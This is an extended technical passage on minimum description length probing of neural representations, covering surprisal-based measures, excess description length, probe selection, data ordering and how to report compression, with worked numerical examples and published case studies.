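SDL removes the dependence on n, but the researcher has to choose ε, and the ranking can depend on that choice. For the imaginary representations A and B, the results are:

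| Target, bits per label | SDL of A | SDL of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 0.2 | infinite | 1,800 |
| 0.05 | infinite | infinite |

A lenient target favours the representation that a probe learns from quickly, while a stricter one favours the representation that eventually predicts better. No representation lets a probe reach a target below the conditional entropy, which the researcher usually does not know.

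Whitney and colleagues suggest two ways to set ε. For a benchmark, they recommend training a large model on the raw inputs with all the labels and using its held-out loss, because that loss is known to be attainable from the raw inputs. For a practical system, ε should come from the requirements. Sample complexity works with any score that improves with more data, so someone who needs an object detector that is right on 80% of video frames can set ε to an error rate of 0.2.

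The benchmark rule works less well in probing, where a layer may have lost information that the input contained, or may never have received it. ELMo's layer 0 lacks context, so its loss may level off above 0.1 nats however many labels the probe gets. If the result is "more than 474,838 labels", a reader can't tell whether a million labels would be enough or whether no number would. Two layers that both miss the target are also hard to compare, even if one comes close. A larger reference model can also have a lower loss, so two studies that follow the same recipe with different reference models may end up with different targets.

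### When the dataset is fixed

Whitney and colleagues have in mind someone who picks a representation now and trains on it later, perhaps with a different amount of data. They accept that the older measures may suit other purposes. For example, they consider held-out performance a reasonable way to choose a representation if only one fixed dataset will ever be available.

There are good reasons to use codelength in the same situation. A typical probing study compares layers on one corpus, so n is the same for every layer. Codelength needs no target, and it reflects partial success. The researcher is not choosing a representation for future use, so a different ranking at another dataset size does not make this one wrong.

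A researcher comparing representations needs to state the number of labelled examples, n, because the result can depend on it. For example, part of speech is easier to extract from ELMo's layer 1 than from layer 0 with 474,838 labelled words, but not with 461.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues proposed excess description length (EDL) in January 2026 as a version of SDL for finite datasets. It needs neither a target nor the best achievable loss:

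EDL = L_online − n × L_test.

L_online is the online codelength, and L_test is the final model's loss per label on held-out data. The second term is the codelength Alice would need to send n new labels using the final model, so the difference is the extra codelength she used because earlier models predicted less well.

In the imaginary example, the final probe on B has a loss of 0.1 bits per label once it has trained on 1,000 labels. At n = 10,000 its EDL is 2,900 − 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,900 bits, and it stays at 1,900 for larger datasets. At n = 500 the probe has learned nothing, so its EDL is 1,000 − 500 × 2 = 0. EDL therefore depends on n while the probe is still learning.

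Donoway and colleagues relate it to a form of SDL that stops at n labels and uses the best loss the model class can achieve, L*, as its target:

EDL = SDL + n(L* − L_test).

The final model's loss cannot be lower than L*, so EDL is at most SDL. For B at n = 500, SDL is 1,000 − 50 = 950 bits and the correction is 500 × (0.1 − 2) = −950 bits, so EDL is zero. As the final loss approaches L*, the per-label difference between SDL and EDL shrinks to zero.

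#### When it can be negative

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is non-negative on average if the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the test data are separate, and no training step raises the expected loss on new data. Under those conditions, the expected loss on each label during training is at least the final model's expected loss, so every term in the sum is zero or positive. A single run can still give a slightly negative value by chance.

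Training with too high a learning rate, or far past the best stopping point, violates the last condition. The paper lists gradient descent on convex losses, with a suitable learning rate, among the methods that satisfy it. A linear probe has a convex loss, but it can still overfit if it trains for many epochs on a few hundred labels, because a falling training loss does not guarantee a falling loss on new data. A clearly negative EDL suggests that the final probe predicts new labels worse than earlier probes did.

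Subtracting the training loss instead, as in the model cost of the online code, can also give a negative result. Yang and colleagues found negative values for three of the 99 networks they trained on CIFAR-100. All three were small networks trained with very strong weight decay, and they fitted fewer than a quarter of their training labels. Yang and colleagues also object that EDL depends on a test set, so it does not measure a model's complexity from its training alone. This can be an advantage in probing, because memorised labels do not count towards EDL.

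#### Random labels

When each example's label is drawn uniformly at random, the online code and the final model both need about log₂ K bits per label. The two terms of EDL therefore cancel, no matter how much of its training set the model has memorised.

Overconfidence can disrupt the cancellation. If 1,000 labels in four classes take 2,100 bits to encode online, and encoding each new label with the final probe takes 2.5 bits, EDL is 2,100 − 2,500 = −400 bits.

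EDL counts memorising the labels of word types as learning on Hewitt and Liang's control labels, because the same words recur in the test data. It can therefore detect labels that have no pattern, but it cannot distinguish a linguistic pattern from an arbitrary one that recurs.

#### Eliciting or teaching

Donoway and colleagues designed EDL to study fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model, rather than probing. They wanted to know whether fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one. The two cases can look identical before fine-tuning, since the model fails the task in both, but an existing ability should take few bits to elicit. They expect EDL per example to fall steadily as the dataset grows if fine-tuning elicits an existing ability, and to rise at first if it teaches a new one.

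*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. *Bits That Count* (2026) measured EDL across several model families, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases it took a few bits from a single example. These measurements also predicted when LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters, would do worse than full fine-tuning.

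An intervention by Donoway and colleagues also supports a causal reading. After they taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation, the information it needed for the target task fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

For a probe on frozen representations, EDL would measure how much the probe had to learn about the property before reaching its final performance. If both EDL and held-out loss are low, the probe would need few bits to find the property in the representation. If EDL is low but the loss is high, the probe would have learned almost nothing. Representation A, for example, has an EDL of zero because its loss never changes, yet it predicts five times worse than B in the end. Researchers should therefore always report a probe's EDL with its final loss. The numerical thresholds from fine-tuning do not transfer to probes, because a probe starts from random weights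 and a fine-tuned model starts from what it learned in pretraining.

### A procedure

Most of what a reader needs is already in the output of one online-code run.

1. **Start small.** Voita and Titov send their first 950 Penn Treebank labels with the uniform code, so up to that point all representations have the same codelength. A reversal like the one at n = 461 would be invisible. Whitney and colleagues started at about 10 labels.
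2. **Plot the loss-data curve.** Draw one curve per representation from the block losses, with a logarithmic horizontal axis. Repeat the run with other seeds and orders to see whether a crossing is larger than the noise.
3. **Do not extrapolate from a flat start.** Donoway and colleagues show with a toy model that a task made up of many separate parts may improve sharply only once the training data cover nearly all of them. Even if 45 tags were equally common, it would take about 200 random words on average to see each one once, and rare tags take far longer.
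4. **Report the codelength at several sizes.** The running total at each block boundary is the codelength for that n, so this needs no extra training. Totals at about 1%, 10% and 100% of the data are enough to show most reversals. If two totals cross, give the size at which they do.
5. **State a target loss and where it came from.** Choose it before looking at the curves. To get SDL, multiply each block's length by the amount its loss exceeds the target, and add up the results. If the last block is still above the target, print the result with a "greater than" sign and leave it out of any ranking by size.
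6. **Try a stricter and a more lenient target.** If the order of the representations changes, report the range of targets over which each order holds.

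## Choosing the probe, its training and the order of the data

A codelength depends on which probe Alice and Bob train, how they train it and the order in which Alice sends the labels. Voita and Titov argue that the probe's settings do not affect the conclusions, "thus no manual search for settings is required", but the experiments support a narrower claim. Later work relies on their argument. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopts MDL probing because the results of ordinary probes depend heavily on hyperparameters, and *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* describes the method as more robust and more comparable across models.

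### Ten probes on one task

Voita and Titov repeated their part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with ten MLP probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 1,000, 500, 250, 100 or 50 units. Each cell in the table gives the lowest and highest result across the ten probes.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real tags, % | 93.5–93.7 | 97.5–97.8 | 97.0–97.3 |
| Accuracy, control tags, % | 92.7–97.2 | 82.0–92.7 | 75.0–89.4 |
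| Online code, real tags, kilobits | 163–173 | 87–96 | 107–116 |
| Online code, control tags, kilobits | 275–438 | 477–790 | 696–1,016 |
| Variational code, real tags, kilobits | 159–163 | 82–85 | 99–103 |
| Variational code, control tags, kilobits | 254–336 | 468–648 | 611–875 |

At layer 0, all but the two probes with 50 units per layer are more accurate on the random control tags than on the real ones. The codelength is shorter for the real tags in all ten settings. Voita and Titov call accuracy wrong in the eight cases where it favors the control tags, but a well-trained probe should predict those tags better at layer 0, where the vectors lack context. Accuracy measures how well the probe predicts the tags, and here it is a poor guide to how much the probe had to learn.

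The real-task codelengths vary by 6% to 10%, and the ranges for different layers do not overlap. For example, the longest online code for layer 1 is shorter than the shortest for layer 2. A researcher who used a different probe on each layer would therefore still get the same order. But ranking the layers by accuracy also puts layer 1 first, layer 2 second and layer 0 last in all ten settings, so this experiment does not show that codelength is safer than accuracy for comparing layers.

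Codelength separated the layers of the probed model more consistently than accuracy did when the random seed changed. Voita and Titov trained the default probe, which has two layers of 1,000 units, from five seeds. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% on the model's layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. With another, it was 97.38% and 97.48%, reversing the order. The codelengths for the model's layers stayed well apart for all five seeds.

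Control codelengths depend much more on the probe. At layer 0 the longest is 59% longer than the shortest, because a narrow probe memorises arbitrary tags poorly, so Alice must send more bits. The ratio of control to real codelength at that layer ranges from 1.7 to 2.7 depending on the probe, so a paper that reports such a ratio needs to specify the probe used.

Voita and Titov's default probe, which has two hidden layers, was also not the best choice. On the real tags, a probe with one hidden layer gave a shorter online code at every width and on every layer of the probed model.

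All ten probes were MLPs with the same optimiser, learning rate and stopping rule. Voita and Titov did not try a linear probe. They varied the settings only for one property of one model, with 950,028 labels. With that many labels, the bits that a probe wastes early on hardly affect the total. Those bits would matter far more on the relation task, which has only 6,851 labels, but Voita and Titov used a single architecture there.

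### The training recipe

Donoway and colleagues point out that the online codelength depends on the learning algorithm and contains no separate penalty for the model's complexity. If a better optimiser helps the probe learn from fewer examples, the code gets shorter even though the representation is the same. The effect of training methods can be large. The three techniques that shortened Bornschein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 code by 28% also shortened their CIFAR-100 code by 14%. Both reductions are larger than any difference among Voita and Titov's ten probes on the real task. On ImageNet, calibration and label smoothing alone shortened the code by 5%.

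A probe on frozen vectors has fewer layers to train, so the training recipe probably matters less, but it still matters for linear probes. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* shows a linear probe on BERT overfitting German part-of-speech tags when its weight decay, the penalty on large weights, is too small.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, tested how much a conclusion depends on the learner. They used the online code to measure whether a question-answering model benefits from seeing the answers to simpler subquestions. They trained one network from random weights and another with the same architecture from pretrained weights. The extra answers shortened the code for both networks, but by less for the pretrained one. Similarly, changing the probe's width changed the size of the effect for the control tags but not its direction.

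### The catch-up problem

A large probe can predict worse than a small one at first and better later. The total length of the online code still includes the extra bits the large probe needed at the start. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij named this the catch-up phenomenon in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) and used it to explain why Bayesian model selection can be slow to reach good predictions.

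Suppose there are four classes, so the uniform code takes 2 bits per label. A small probe takes 1 bit per label throughout. A large one overfits and takes 3 bits for each of the first 1,000 labels, then 0.8 bits for each later one. After 1,000 labels the large probe has used 2,000 more bits than the small one. It saves 0.2 bits on every further label, so it needs another 10,000 labels to make up the difference. At 5,000 labels the totals are 5,000 bits for the small probe and 6,200 for the large one, although the large probe has predicted the last 4,000 labels better.

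Blier and Ollivier observed this on CIFAR-10. The deep convolutional network that gave their shortest single-model code used fewer bits per label than the uniform code after about 1,000 images, but its total codelength stayed above the uniform code's until about 5,000. A network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units did worse than the uniform code for the first 10,000 labels.

Some early loss comes from the inputs rather than the probe. Bornschein and colleagues overlaid three handwritten digits in red, green and blue and used the red digit as the label. They trained networks on the red channel alone, on red and green, and on all three. Held-out performance after training on 100,000 images did not clearly favour any set of inputs. The codelength was about 300 nats shorter for red alone, because the other networks added hundreds of nats in the first 2,000 or so examples while they learned to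 ignore the distractors. A measure of extractability should count this loss, because the inputs caused it. In Blier and Ollivier's case, a different network would have avoided the loss on the same inputs. When only one of two representations needs a large probe, using that probe for both mixes the two kinds of loss.

### Letting Alice choose a probe for each block

The simplest remedy is to train several probes and encode each block with the one that gives the shortest code. Alice can see the block's labels, so she can work out which probe that is and tell Bob. In the example, she would use the small probe for the first 1,000 labels and the large one afterwards. The total at 5,000 labels would be 1,000 + 3,200 = 4,200 bits, plus the bits needed to tell Bob which probes she chose.

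Those announcements add few bits. Perez and colleagues count log₂ M bits per block for M models. They combined ten kinds of text classifier on 10,000 examples of a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used nine blocks and sent the first with the uniform code, so the choices added 8 × log₂ 10, or about 27 bits. Blier and Ollivier switched between the uniform code, a small convolutional network and two differently trained versions of a deep one. This reduced the CIFAR-10 codelength from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits, about as much as choosing only the training time for each block. On MNIST, switching reduced the codelength only from 4.10 to 4.05 kilobits.

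### Readout model switching

Li and colleagues let the probes share the work label by label, in a method they call readout model switching. K probes predict in parallel, and Bob weights them by how well they have done so far:

1. Give each probe a weight of 1/K.
2. Before label t, replace each weight wₖ with (1 − αₜ)wₖ + αₜ/K, where αₜ = (m − 1)/t, capped at 1.
3. Average the probes' probabilities using these weights, and add −log₂ of the averaged probability of the correct label to the codelength.
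4. Multiply each weight by the probability that its probe gave to the correct label, then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
5. Train every probe on the new label and on replayed earlier ones, and return to step 2.

If two probes each have a weight of 0.5 and assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct label, the average is 0.6 and encoding the label takes 0.74 bits. The new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. With αₜ = 0.1, step 2 then changes them to 0.725 and 0.275. This redistribution keeps a poor probe's weight from becoming negligible, so a probe that starts badly can gain most of the weight once it improves.

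The procedure is exact inference in a hidden Markov model, where the hidden state is the probe that predicts each label and αₜ sets the probability of a change. Li and colleagues used m = 11 for most of their experiments, which makes αₜ 1% at label 1,000 and 0.1% at label 10,000. Bob can calculate all the weights from labels he already has, so Alice doesn't need to tell him when the probe changes.

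Without step 2, the result is an ordinary Bayesian mixture, which assumes that a single probe is right for the whole sequence. Its codelength is never shorter than the best single probe's and at most log₂ K bits longer. Switching can give a shorter codelength than any single probe. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that the Bayesian mixture did far worse than their method, while van Erven and colleagues' own switching scheme came very close to matching it.

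#### What the regret bound guarantees

Li and colleagues compare their code with an ideal one built with advance knowledge of the best probe for each stretch of data and the best weights for each probe. They prove that the expected extra length of their code grows only logarithmically with the number of labels N, so the extra length per label shrinks towards zero.

Part of the excess pays for learning the probes' weights. The rest pays for switching, and with m − 1 switches it is at most

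m log₂ K + (m − 1) log₂(N/(m − 1)) bits.

With four candidate probes and one switch between probes, specifying which probes are used and where the switch occurs among the 950,028 labels of the Penn Treebank takes 24 bits. This is negligible compared with a codelength of about 90 kilobits.

The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the models belong to the exponential family (a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian) and that training finds the maximum-likelihood weights. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks trained by gradient descent break the last two assumptions. They argue that the code remains usable for choosing between models if training approaches the best solution as the data grow. The bound on the switching part does not need these assumptions, because it concerns only the weighting of the probes.

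#### Results on 19 image datasets

Li and colleagues applied the method to frozen image encoders on the 19 classification datasets of VTAB, a benchmark whose tasks range from classifying everyday photographs to judging distances and counting objects. They ranked the encoders on each dataset and averaged the ranks, so a lower average is better. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are network architectures. "Supervised" means training on labelled images, and the other names are training methods that don't use labels.

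| Encoder and training | Accuracy, linear probe | Accuracy, best MLP | Codelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 2.26 | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 2.37 | 2.63 | 2.53 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 3.84 | 3.24 | 3.79 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 4.18 | 4.21 | 4.16 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 4.53 | 4.63 | 4.21 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 3.82 | 4.45 | 4.42 |

The supervised ResNet-50 ranks third with a linear probe, fifth with the best MLP and last by codelength. Li and colleagues take such changes as evidence that accuracy ranks encoders inconsistently when the probe varies. But the reordering among the last four encoders could be chance, because their average ranks lie within 1.4 of each other in every column, and two average ranks must differ by 1.894 to be significantly different under the paper's test.

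The weights are clearer evidence that no single probe suits every task. On everyday photographs, the probe that most often had the highest weight was usually linear or had one hidden layer. On tasks about counts, positions and angles, it usually had two to seven hidden layers. The kind of dataset mattered more than how the encoder had been trained. A linear probe may therefore give a long codelength for some properties mainly because it is too simple.

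### Choosing the probe by its evidence

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* also gives each representation the probe that suits it best, but chooses the probe by Bayesian model evidence. This evidence is the probability behind the exact Bayesian code, which averages over the probe's prior. Each specification P consists of the probe's architecture and the strength of its weight decay, which sets the width of the prior. A probe that is too simple gives the true labels a low probability. A probe that is too flexible also does this, because it spreads its probability over many possible label sequences. The researcher calculates the evidence for each P and compares representations by the highest evidence each one achieves.

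The probe with the highest evidence therefore has the shortest Bayesian code, but Alice must also tell Bob which P she chose. This takes few bits when P consists of an architecture and one weight decay per layer. The paper also tries a separate weight decay for every weight of a linear probe. Alice would then have to send Bob thousands of extra numbers, so the maximised evidence would no longer give the full message length.

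The paper estimates the evidence with the Laplace approximation, which trains the probe and then fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, using the curvature of the loss there to set its width. Unlike the variational code, this approximation doesn't guarantee an upper bound on the codelength, so the estimate can be too short.

Four of the 28 tasks are sentence-level tasks in English, and the other 24 cover grammatical properties of words and the relations between words in six languages. The candidate probes are a linear probe and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units. On the word-level tasks, the paper compares multilingual BERT with fastText, an older method that builds one vector per word from its letter sequences and ignores context. The controls are random vectors, assigned either to each occurrence of a word or to each word type.

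FastText had higher evidence than BERT for tense, and for every word-level property in Turkish. According to the paper, fastText does well in Turkish because its letter sequences capture the chains of suffixes that form Turkish words. BERT was better for case in the other languages and for grammatical relations in all six. Random vectors never beat pretrained ones. Most pretrained representations did best with an MLP on the word-level and relation tasks, which is a reason not to use linear probes by default. A linear probe was always best on two of the sentence tasks, but the evidence there was barely higher than for random vectors, so the probes may have learned only to predict the most common answer.

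Voita and Titov give every representation the same probe, whereas *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* argues that a fair comparison gives each representation its own best probe. With a shared probe, the result measures how easily that particular probe learns the property, which is reasonable if the probe stands for a real use, such as a linear monitor that someone intends to deploy. For a general claim about how easily the property can be extracted, it is better to use each representation's best probe, because the shortest of several upper bounds is the closest estimate.

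### The order of the examples

The labels sent first take the most bits, so the total depends on which examples come first and on whether the early blocks contain every class. If the examples are sorted by class or source, the early probes train on data unlike the examples they predict next, and the codelength can exceed that of the uniform code. Shuffling prevents this, but different shuffles still give slightly different totals.

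The length of the exact Bayesian code does not depend on the order of the data, because the evidence is the joint probability of all the labels, which is the same in any order. The length of the online code can change with the order because a trained network is not an exact Bayesian predictor.

Li and colleagues measured how much the order of the data affects the codelength for the supervised ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Over five shuffles of the 50,000 labelled examples, the codelength was 55,906 nats with a standard deviation of 134 (0.24%). The encoders ranked just above and below it had codelengths of 50,969 and 60,549, so the order of the data could hardly have changed its rank. They report this test for only one encoder and one dataset, and the relative effect is likely to be larger on some of their other datasets, which have only two or three thousand labels.

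Li and colleagues also mention Rissanen's 1986 suggestion to use the order that gives the shortest code, but they reject it because finding that order would take too much computation. The sender would also have to transmit the order. For 1,000 examples, this takes about 8,500 bits, more than four times the length of the uniform code for 1,000 labels in four classes. Picking the best of five random shuffles would add only 2.3 bits, but the mean code length is a better summary because it does not depend on how many shuffles someone tried.

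Perez and colleagues report the mean and standard error over five random seeds, each of which changes the order of the examples, the initial weights and the randomness in training. To compare two representations, A and B, a researcher should use the same five shuffles for both and subtract the codelengths within each shuffle. Suppose the codelengths for A are 580, 600, 590, 610 and 570 bits, and those for B are 600, 618, 612, 628 and 592. The two ranges overlap, but B's codelength is 18 to 22 bits longer in every shuffle.

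### A default and its computing cost

For most studies, a small set of probes is enough:

- **Probes.** Train a linear probe and MLPs with one and two hidden layers of about 250 units. Let Alice use the best of the three, or the uniform code, for each block. With ten blocks after the first, her choices add 20 bits.
- **Training.** Hold out 10% of the labels already sent, and use them to decide when to stop and to calibrate the probabilities. Perez and colleagues also use them to choose hyperparameters. They search only on the first seed and reuse the best settings for the others.
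- **Order.** Use five shuffles, the same ones for every representation, with new initial weights each time.
- **Check.** Keep the codelength of each probe on its own. If the representations come out in a different order with different probes, the conclusion depends on the probe.

One online codelength takes about as much computation as one ordinary probe, so three probes and five shuffles require about 15 ordinary training runs per representation, or 480 for all the layers of a 32-layer model. The vectors need to be computed only once. Separating out the model codelength means training another probe on all the labels in each run, which doubles the total.

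Full readout model switching can take far more compute. Li and colleagues combined eight architectures with 576 hyperparameter settings, giving 4,608 probes for each encoder and dataset. A researcher with limited compute can first run the MLP with one hidden layer on every layer of the encoder, using a single shuffle of the data, then use the full set of probes and shuffles only for the layers whose codelengths are close.

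## Comparing layers, models and tasks, and reporting the result

Codelengths in bits are enough to compare two layers on the same labels. Comparing tasks requires a ratio, and the usual one, compression, can be high even for representations that contain nothing about the property.

### Which number to report

| Comparison | Main number | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of one model, same labels | Codelength in bits | Number of labels, accuracy |
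| Different models, same labels | Codelength in bits | Codelength for an untrained copy of each model |
| Different tasks or datasets | Label-frequency codelength divided by measured codelength | Compression, number of labels and classes |
| How much the probe had to learn | Model cost or EDL | The loss subtracted, final held-out loss |

Dividing the codelength by the uniform codelength does not change the ranking of representations when they all encode the same labels. Comparisons between datasets need this division because a larger dataset has a longer code. Neither the codelength nor the ratio isolates effort, so a claim about effort needs the model cost or EDL.

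*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* reports "space saving", which is 1 minus the measured codelength divided by the uniform codelength. Compressions of 2, 10 and 20 correspond to space savings of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95. Both measures always rank results in the same order, but halving an already short code barely changes the space saving. The advantage of space saving is that it is negative when the code is longer than the uniform code, which makes these cases easy to spot.

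Researchers should state their formula for compression and check it. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* defines compression as the online codelength divided by the uniform codelength, which is the inverse of the usual ratio, yet treats higher values as stronger encoding.

### When the labels are unbalanced

Suppose that 90% of the labels belong to one class and 10% to another. The uniform code spends 1 bit per label. The label-frequency code spends

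−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits,

so compression is 1/0.469, or 2.1, before anyone looks at a representation. The table compares three imaginary results, each with 10,000 labels.

| Class shares | Uniform, bits | Label frequencies, bits | Measured, bits | Compression | Label frequencies ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90/10 | 10,000 | 4,690 | 4,000 | 2.5 | 1.17 |
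| 90/10, vectors of pure noise | 10,000 | 4,690 | 4,690 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The first two representations have the same compression, but the first saves 6,000 bits beyond what the class frequencies alone would save, while the second saves only 690.

Rare classes have a similar effect. If a task has 45 possible labels but only two of them appear, equally often, the uniform code uses 5.5 bits per label where 1 would be enough, so pure noise reaches a compression of 5.5.

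Every study should therefore include the label-frequency code as a second baseline. Its length is n H(y), so it takes no training. It is slightly too short for a fair comparison, because Bob also has to learn the class shares. With K classes, that takes roughly (K − 1)/2 × log₂ n bits, or about 440 bits for the Penn Treebank tags, which is negligible next to 96 kilobits. The first block adds more if it is long and Alice sends it with the uniform code. A researcher can include both costs by running the online code with every vector replaced by zeros, so that the probe can learn only the class shares.

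Published datasets are often unbalanced enough for this to matter. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) predicted writers' gender from representations of their texts. Men wrote 79% of the Reddit posts in the source data, 75% of the Facebook posts by members of Congress and 55% of the posts from Fitocracy, a fitness site. A code that uses only these class shares achieves compressions of 1.35, 1.24 and 1.01. Lauscher and colleagues drew 20,000 posts from each source. If the samples kept those shares, part of any difference in codelength between the sources comes from the balance of the labels.

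### Where three models hold linguistic information

In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) compared the 12-layer versions of three language models. BERT is trained to fill in hidden words, XLNet to predict the words of a sentence in shuffled order, and ELECTRA to detect which words another network has replaced. The researchers froze the models and measured compression with the online code on five of the tasks that Voita and Titov had used.

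Many earlier studies located information by weight mixing, which trains a single probe on a weighted sum of all the layers. They interpreted a large learned weight as a sign that the layer mattered. Fayyaz and colleagues object that the weights also compensate for the lengths of the vectors. A layer whose vectors are ten times shorter than the others needs ten times the weight to contribute equally. XLNet's embedding layer has far shorter vectors than its other layers, so a large weight there is weak evidence about its content. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore doubt another group's conclusion, based on such weights, that XLNet relies heavily on its embedding layer for coreference.

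MDL probing avoids the problem by giving each layer its own probe and codelength. But vector length can still matter, because a probe with a fixed learning rate may learn slowly from very short vectors. Rescaling every layer's vectors to the same average length before probing removes that difference. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest the same rescaling for anyone who still uses weight mixing.

The table gives the F1 score of a probe on the mixed layers, followed by the compression of the best single layer.

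| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 94.18 / 15.25 | 93.93 / 14.13 | 94.77 / 16.15 |
| Entities | 95.61 / 16.87 | 95.51 / 15.46 | 96.07 / 16.88 |
| Semantic roles | 90.91 / 13.94 | 90.56 / 13.32 | 91.69 / 14.44 |
| Coreference | 91.17 / 4.58 | 91.34 / 3.97 | 92.94 / 5.88 |
| Relations | 80.63 / 3.04 | 82.07 / 2.97 | 82.41 / 3.37 |

ELECTRA comes first on every task by both measures, although its lead over BERT in compression on entities is only 0.01. The labels are the same within a row, so the ratio of two models' compressions also gives the ratio of their codelengths. XLNet's code for coreference is 48% longer than ELECTRA's, while their F1 scores differ by 1.6 points. The two measures rank BERT and XLNet differently on coreference and relations, where XLNet has the higher F1 score and BERT has the higher compression. This is weak evidence that codelength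 measures something F1 doesn't, because the F1 probe could combine all the layers, while the codelength comes from a single layer.

Compression rises towards the middle layers of all three models and falls towards the last. To summarise the position of the information, Fayyaz and colleagues calculate a centre of gravity,

Σ ℓ c(ℓ) / Σ c(ℓ),

where c(ℓ) is the compression at layer ℓ. The centre lies earlier in XLNet than in BERT and later in ELECTRA. They suspect that the training task is responsible. BERT and XLNet have to recover the original words at the end, which may push out more abstract information, whereas ELECTRA needs context to detect a replacement. After further training on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the centre usually moved to earlier layers.

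The centre of gravity is a crude summary because compression does not fall to zero when a layer contains no information about the property. Suppose class shares alone give a compression of 2 at layers 0 to 11, and only layer 12 does better, with 4. The centre is then 6.4, close to the middle of the network. Subtracting 2 from each layer's compression before calculating the centre moves it to 12, where the information is. A plot of codelength by layer that includes both baselines avoids this problem.

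### When better models do not have shorter codes

Lauscher and colleagues used the online code with Voita and Titov's block boundaries, a two-layer probe and five random initialisations. They compared RoBERTa with several sizes of DeBERTa, a newer model that does better on general language benchmarks. The DeBERTa models did much better on a control task, judging whether sentences are grammatical. On gender and age they had no overall advantage, and the large RoBERTa did about as well as the large DeBERTa or better.

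Lauscher and colleagues also probed RoBERTa-style models trained on between 1 million and 30 billion words. Models trained on more text encoded more sociodemographic information, and average F1 still rose by 8.56 points in the last step, from 1 billion to 30 billion words. In most models this information was easiest to extract from the higher layers, but some models showed the opposite on some datasets, and the layers differed less than on the grammar task. Codelength showed the same trends as F1, so it did not change any conclusion, but Lauscher and colleagues took the agreement as support for their results.

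In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021), Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues asked whether a language model must learn linguistic structure to do well at its training task. They repeatedly removed a share of a network's weights, reset the remaining ones to their initial values and retrained it, which gave a series of models with the same architecture and increasing loss. Across the whole series, models with higher loss generally had worse probing scores.

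The relation disappeared among the better models. For CoVe, an encoder from a translation model, ordinary probe scores did not vary significantly with training loss. Nikoulina and colleagues then tried the online code on phrase types, expecting that a measure of effort might separate the models. Instead, the models with indistinguishable codelengths covered an even wider range of cross-entropies, from 1.9 to 2.5. If those values are in nats, the worst of these models has nearly twice the perplexity of the best.

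Nikoulina and colleagues explain that the best models contain more information than the probe needs, so pruning can remove some of it without harm. CoVe's design may also contribute, because its representations include ordinary word vectors that pruning did not change, and a probe can use those even if the rest of the network changes. In either case, equal codelengths on one property do not show that two models are equally good, and a better model may not have a shorter code.

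A comparison also means something different if the representations are not frozen. In *EigenNoise*, Heidenreich and Williams (2022) used MDL probing to compare word vectors trained on a large corpus, random vectors, and vectors calculated from a formula for word frequencies. With frozen vectors, the calculated ones did worse than random ones on part-of-speech tags and named entities. When training could also update the vectors, the codelengths for the calculated vectors fell by more than half and approached those for the corpus-trained vectors, while those for the random vectors barely improved. The second result should be reported as showing that the calculated vectors are a good starting point for training, not that they already contained the information.

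### A probe on explanation scores

The method also works on vectors that are not hidden states, because neither the labels nor the code depends on where the input vectors come from. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026) applies it to highlight explanations, which score each word of a prompt by its influence on the answer.

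Some prompts contain a question and a passage whose answer contradicts the one the model would give from memory. In one example, the passage places a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara. The model answers either from the passage or from memory, and a useful explanation should reveal which. Other prompts contain two passages, and the explanation should reveal which one the model used.

The researchers tested four explanation methods on five models, from GPT2-XL to Qwen2.5-7B, and four datasets:

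- Feature ablation replaces one token at a time with padding and measures the change in the answer's score.
- Integrated gradients adds up the answer's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.
- The attention method uses the weights of the most influential attention head in the last layer.
- MechLight, their own method, finds the head in any layer that most favours the chosen answer over its rival, and uses that head's attention weights.

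The probe predicts the source of the model's answer from the five highest scores in the passage, or the five highest from each passage when there are two. A short code therefore means that the source is easy to learn to predict from these scores alone.

Sun and colleagues changed the online code. They first train the probe, a two-layer MLP, on 10% of the data, then update it after every ten examples instead of retraining it at a few widely spaced boundaries. They report the average number of bits per example over ten shuffles. They do not explain how they count the labels in the first 10%. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, the uniform code for those labels would add 0.1 bits per example, so the choice could affect a comparison with other studies. It does not affect the ranking of the explanation methods, because they all have the same labels.

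Bits per example are also hard to compare between models. A result of 0.45 bits is hardly better than the label-frequency code for a model that answers from the passage 90% of the time, but it saves more than half the bits for a model that does so half of the time. Dividing by the entropy of each model's labels would solve this.

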